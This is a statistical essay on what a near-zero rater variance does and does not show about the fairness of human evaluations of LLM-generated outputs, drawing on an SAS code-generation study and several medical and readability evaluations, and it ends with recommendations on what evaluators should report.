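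**(5 × 0.07 + 2 × 4.89 + 3 × 4.40) / 10 = 2.3**

About 2.3 of the 2.80 residual variance therefore comes from differences between programs, which leaves roughly 0.5 for inconsistent scoring and everything else. The large residual variance shows that the programs varied a great deal in quality, but it is no evidence that the raters were consistent.

Omitting the output effect also lowers the estimated rater variance, as it did for raters A, B and C, but here the correction is small in absolute terms. The fitted model assumes that each rater's average contains noise with a variance of 2.80 divided by the number of scores. Raters in groups 1, 2 and 3 gave 3,105, 1,242 and 1,863 scores each, so this assumed noise averages about 0.0016. Most of it can't have made raters differ, because everyone in a trio scored the same programs. Adding all of it back gives an upper value for the corrected estimate:

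**0.0014 + 0.0016 = 0.003**

This variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05 points on the rating scale. With six degrees of freedom and normally distributed intercepts, the 95% limits are roughly 0.035 and 0.12 points. So the raters within each trio had very similar averages, and Song and colleagues are right that leniency made little difference to the final scores. The standard deviation is better evidence for their conclusion than the comparison with 2.80.

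### A significant gap that disappears

Leaving out the output effect mattered more for the comparison between GPT 4.0 and GPT 3.5. In the mixed model, GPT 4.0 scored 0.0607 points higher per criterion, with a standard error of 0.0300, which is significant at the 5% level. In a separate analysis of total scores, it led by 0.6071 points, which is the same lead summed over ten criteria. But Song and colleagues' bootstrapped 95% interval for the total lead ran from −1.59 to 2.73, so the lead was far from significant.

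The mixed model treats the 6,210 scores for each LLM as independent apart from the rater intercepts, which gives its standard error of √(2 × 2.8027/6,210) = 0.0300. But each program received 30 scores, and an error that prevents output sets 15 of them to zero at once. The bootstrap treats each program's total as one observation, and its interval implies a standard error of about 0.11 points per criterion, nearly four times as large.

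The bootstrap also has a weakness, because it resamples the programs as if the three LLMs had faced different tasks. A paired analysis would give a narrower interval, but the gap would become significant only if the two LLMs' totals on the same task had a correlation above about 0.92. That is unlikely because the totals depend so much on whether a particular program runs. Song and colleagues conclude from the total scores that no model was clearly better overall, which is the safer conclusion. However, the table that reports the near-zero rater variance marks GPT 4.0's lead as significant.

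### Four meanings of fairness

Specialists in educational testing have argued for decades about what makes a test fair. *Doing Justice to Fairness*, a chapter on assessment, observes that fairness still has no agreed place within the older concept of validity. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* reports that the 2014 edition of the main American testing standards extends fairness beyond the usual statistical checks. It adds that anyone who calls a test fair should have to show that it is.

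In evaluations of LLM outputs, "fair" can mean at least four things, and a small rater variance supports them to very different degrees:

| Meaning | What a near-zero rater variance supports |
|---|---|
| Every model faces the same standard | Very little, because general leniency cancels in a crossed design anyway |
| The scores don't depend on who gave them | A similar panel would probably give a similar average |
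| The scores are accurate by the right standard | Nothing, unless other evidence shows that the raters were right |
| The panel represents the people whom the outputs affect | Nothing if the raters are alike; if they are diverse, that the groups have similar average leniency |

The SAS study's good evidence of equal treatment comes from its design. All three raters in a group scored all three LLMs, so even a rater variance of 1 would have left the gaps between the LLMs unchanged. In a section on ethics and fairness, *StatLLM* cites random ordering, hidden model names and three independent graders per program, which are better grounds for claiming fairness than a near-zero rater variance. Raters could still have favoured one model, which a rater intercept doesn't capture. Llama often offered several solutions to one problem, so raters could have learned to recognise its programs.

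Few teams test whether such blinding worked. Ozcan and Allaf (2026) did so in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*. Three orthodontists who had scored answers by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each looked at 30 answers again and tried to name the model. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the models' styles did little to reveal which model had written an answer.

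A near-zero rater variance mainly bears on whether the scores depend on who gave them. With a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the averages of two similar trios of raters would typically differ by less than 0.05. But this applies only to averages. One program's score can still depend on the rater if raters disagree about that program, which the model counts as residual variance.

The SAS study contains evidence that its raters' scores were inaccurate even though they agreed. Group 1 gave the programs 94% of the available points for code quality, although the programs earned only 61% for running without errors and 52% for their results. For GPT 3.5, the readers of the code awarded 4.7 out of 5 for correct dataset and variable names, while the readers of the log awarded 3.1 for the absence of errors in those names. Part of this gap arises because any error that prevents output earns a zero,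 and incomplete data imports caused some failures. But Song and colleagues also report that wrong names often caused programs to fail. The three readers of the code probably overlooked some of the same faults, which would have made their scores more alike.

The raters may also not represent the people who use the programs. Song and colleagues motivate their study partly by the risk to non-experts, who can't easily tell whether a program is right, but their evaluators were statistics faculty and PhD candidates. These experts gave GPT 3.5's programs an average of 4.9 out of 5 for readability and structure. A beginner might not find the programs as easy to follow, and no analysis of the experts' leniency could reveal that.

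### Bias that every rater shares

Suppose three raters know which model wrote each output, and all of them give model A an extra half point because of its reputation. A's lead is then half a point too large. The rater variance stays at zero because the raters are equally lenient. The rater-by-model variance also stays at zero, because it measures how much raters differ in their preference for A. Their shared preference becomes part of the estimated effect of A, where it can't be distinguished from quality.

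The experiment in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) shows how such a shared preference could arise. Each of the 162 participants was assigned one of six GPT or Claude models and first read a page describing either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5, for instance. They then worked with the model on an image, a message to a recruiter and some humorous acronyms. Participants rated the model before and after the session, and GPT-5 graded the finished work.

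Before using the model, participants who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. The gap was smaller but still present after they completed three tasks with the model. The quality of their work followed the model's actual capability (a standardised effect of 0.44), and the description had no significant effect on it (0.14, p = 0.28). Changes in participants' ratings were closely related to whether the model had met their expectations and barely related to the quality of their work.

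The effect of the descriptions is the strongest part of this evidence, because Morabito and colleagues assigned them at random. The claim that ratings reflect expectations more than performance is less secure. Human graders of the finished work agreed only weakly with one another (a correlation of 0.30), and GPT-5 agreed with them about as weakly. Grades this noisy would hide much of any real link between quality and ratings. The link between ratings and met expectations is also only a correlation, and someone who liked a model would probably say both that it was good and that it had met expectations.

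Participants in the experiment also rated a whole model after using it, which leaves more room for expectations to influence the rating than scoring separate outputs with a rubric. The experiment is therefore a reason to hide model names, as Song and colleagues did, but it doesn't show that blinded scores are biased in the same way. When the name can't be hidden, Morabito and colleagues suggest measuring each rater's expectations and including them in the analysis.

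Hiding the model's name doesn't prevent every shared bias, because raters can still react to features of the text, such as its length. In the orthodontic study, Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words, about twice as many as Claude's 265 or GPT-4o's 288. Gemini scored 0.19 points higher than Claude overall, but 0.065 points lower after adjustment for length. Across both languages, length correlated with the total score at 0.75. Some of this correlation arises because the English answers were longer and scored higher than the Turkish ones, but the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.63 even among English answers by the same model.

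Whether this is bias depends on why the longer answers scored higher. A longer answer can cover more of what a patient asked, and Ozcan and Allaf found the strongest relationship with length for comprehensiveness. Adjusting for length would remove a real advantage if the longer answers scored higher because they covered more, but it would be right if the orthodontists simply took length as a sign of care. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives some reason to suspect that they did, since its evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better whether or not the references were credible. The rater variance can't show which explanation is correct, because it would be equally small if all three orthodontists rewarded useful detail or all three rewarded padding.

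Sunkavalli found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy in automated essay scoring. LLM judges gave stable results after very few repeated scorings, but they were less accurate than a second trained human on the Brazilian essays and on three of four other sets.

### Scores that leave little room for leniency

As in the earlier Rasch example, a rater's severity affects the score of an outstanding output less than that of an ordinary one. An evaluation of easy tasks can therefore have a small rater variance even if the same raters would differ widely on harder ones. In the SAS study, the average score for code quality was 4.7 out of 5, so no rater could have averaged more than 0.3 points above it.

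The three orthodontists agreed closely, but their accuracy and safety scores barely distinguished one answer from another. Scores of 4 or 5, near the top of the scale, made up 88% of the accuracy scores and 92% of the safety scores. Any two orthodontists were within a point of each other at least 90% of the time, but the intraclass correlations were 0.03 for accuracy and 0.01 for safety because the answers' average scores hardly differed. One orthodontist gave three answers the lowest safety score, while both colleagues gave those answers a 4 or 5. Ozcan and Allaf interpret this as isolated dissent. It could also mean that one orthodontist noticed a danger the other two missed, and only a closer look at the answers could settle this.

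The problem is greater for rare errors. *Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models* had 20 experts judge 480 explanations of immune processes, with two experts for each. None of the 960 ratings reported a definite critical error, although 54 were marked "uncertain". The experts therefore didn't differ at all on definite critical errors, but the article rightly warns that this doesn't show the models were free of serious faults.

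Raters can also have equal intercepts when their differences in severity cancel out across criteria, as opposite preferences for two models did in an earlier example. The SAS model would not detect such differences because it gives each member of group 1 a single intercept for five criteria.

Adjusting the scores before the analysis can remove all differences in leniency from the data. In a pilot round, the three orthodontists averaged 3.31, 3.79 and 4.17 on the same 15 answers. Ozcan and Allaf clarified the rubric and then shifted each rater's scores in the main round so that the averages matched. They also published results from the unadjusted scores, the only ones that could show how much the raters still differed in leniency.

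Discussion between raters has an even stronger effect. In *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians scored 12 texts on 16 items and had to discuss 14 of the 192 item scores. Afterwards they agreed on everything, so the rater variance and the residual variance between raters are both zero in the consensus scores. Miao and colleagues sensibly calculated reliability from the scores before discussion, since agreement is a basis for inferring reliability when the coders worked independently of one another (Krippendorff, *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*).

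### Panels of similar people

As with the convenience panels discussed earlier, agreement among similar raters is little evidence of how other people would score. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI-written surveys of scientific literature, had two doctoral students and an experienced researcher score 40 surveys. Average agreement among these three, among LLM judges, and between the two groups exceeded 0.80, and the paper concludes that the evaluation was reliable. That conclusion is fair for similar academics using the same rubric, but readers from other fields might want different things from a survey, and the agreement figures can't rule this out.

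One inexpensive check is to add an outside annotator. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) used five annotators, but four were its own authors, who might have shared assumptions about what they hoped to find. Agreement with the fifth, external annotator was at least as high as agreement among the authors. One person is a small test, but low agreement would have been an important warning.

Larger panels can also reveal minority views that small ones miss. In *Anesthesiologists’ Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers*, three of 26 anaesthesiologists called the answer to "what if I wake up?" poor. A panel of three drawn at random from those 26 would have had a 68% chance of including none of the dissenters. The dissenters may have been wrong, but without their ratings the team would have had no reason to investigate.

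Similar raters can also make it hard to interpret a difference between outputs. All three orthodontists worked in Turkey, and they scored English answers higher than Turkish ones on every criterion (3.92 against 3.51 overall). The models may give worse answers in Turkish, or Turkish orthodontists may expect more from a text in the language they use with their patients. Ozcan and Allaf list both possibilities and acknowledge that their design can't distinguish them.

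### When a small variance is what good scoring should produce

A defender of the SAS study could fairly object that this treats success as grounds for suspicion. Whether a program ran without errors is a matter of fact, so competent people reading the same log should agree. Automatic marks prevent pointless variation, and quality controllers catch mistakes. If trained raters using clear rules differed widely in leniency, we would have reason to distrust the scores, so a small variance should make us trust them more.

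Evaluations of other factual tasks support this view. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored 360 responses to clinical cases on a scale from 0 to 24. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was 0.972, and agreement on how urgently the patient needed care was almost perfect. A third expert decided only the 18 responses with the largest disagreements, so adjudication can't explain the high agreement. The experts probably agreed because they knew the right answers and applied the rubric carefully.

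The objection is correct about factual criteria, where a large rater variance would be a bad sign. But a small variance is necessary but not sufficient for good scoring, since careless raters who pass everything would also produce it. The agreement in the clinical study is convincing because the right diagnosis and urgency were known independently of the raters. For the SAS programs, a computer can check whether the code runs and compare its results with those of the hand-checked program.

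The objection is weaker where raters have to judge degrees of quality. Training alone doesn't guarantee agreement on such judgements. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), eight trained raters scored documents from a field experiment without knowing the experimental condition, and their intraclass correlation was only 0.56. Readability, one of the SAS criteria, can be especially contentious. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the readability scores that nine computer science students had given 124 pieces of Java code. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.23. When a panel shows almost no differences on a criterion like this, the scores may be near the top of the scale or the raters may be unusually alike. A team should check for both before attributing the agreement to good scoring.

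The SAS evaluation was probably fair to its three models in the sense of treating them equally, and its factual criteria were probably scored well. The study's design and the nature of those criteria justify both conclusions. The rater variance of 0.0014 also shows that leniency within each trio barely affected the final averages.

### What to report beside the variance

A team that wants readers to judge the fairness of its evaluation can report the following with the rater variance:

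- The number of raters for each criterion, how the team recruited and trained them, and an upper limit for the rater standard deviation in points.
- The full statistical model, including the output variance, so that readers can separate differences in quality from inconsistent scoring.
- The share of scores that rules fixed automatically, the share at the top and bottom of each scale, and the number that changed through discussion or review. The rater variance should come from the independent scores before any change.
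- Each rater's average for every criterion and every model. Sachdeva and Boudol extend this kind of check to the content of the text, testing whether a rater is harsher when a comment targets a particular group.
- The raters' accuracy on some outputs with known faults, which is the most direct test for shared mistakes.
- The results of a blinding check, and the comparison between models with and without adjustment for length.
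- How disagreement varies from output to output. He and colleagues found that six raters' scores for how well a message described or explained a code change spread over at least two points, on a scale from 0 to 4, for nearly half of 400 messages, which a single agreement figure had concealed.
- The individual scores, with an anonymous code for each rater.
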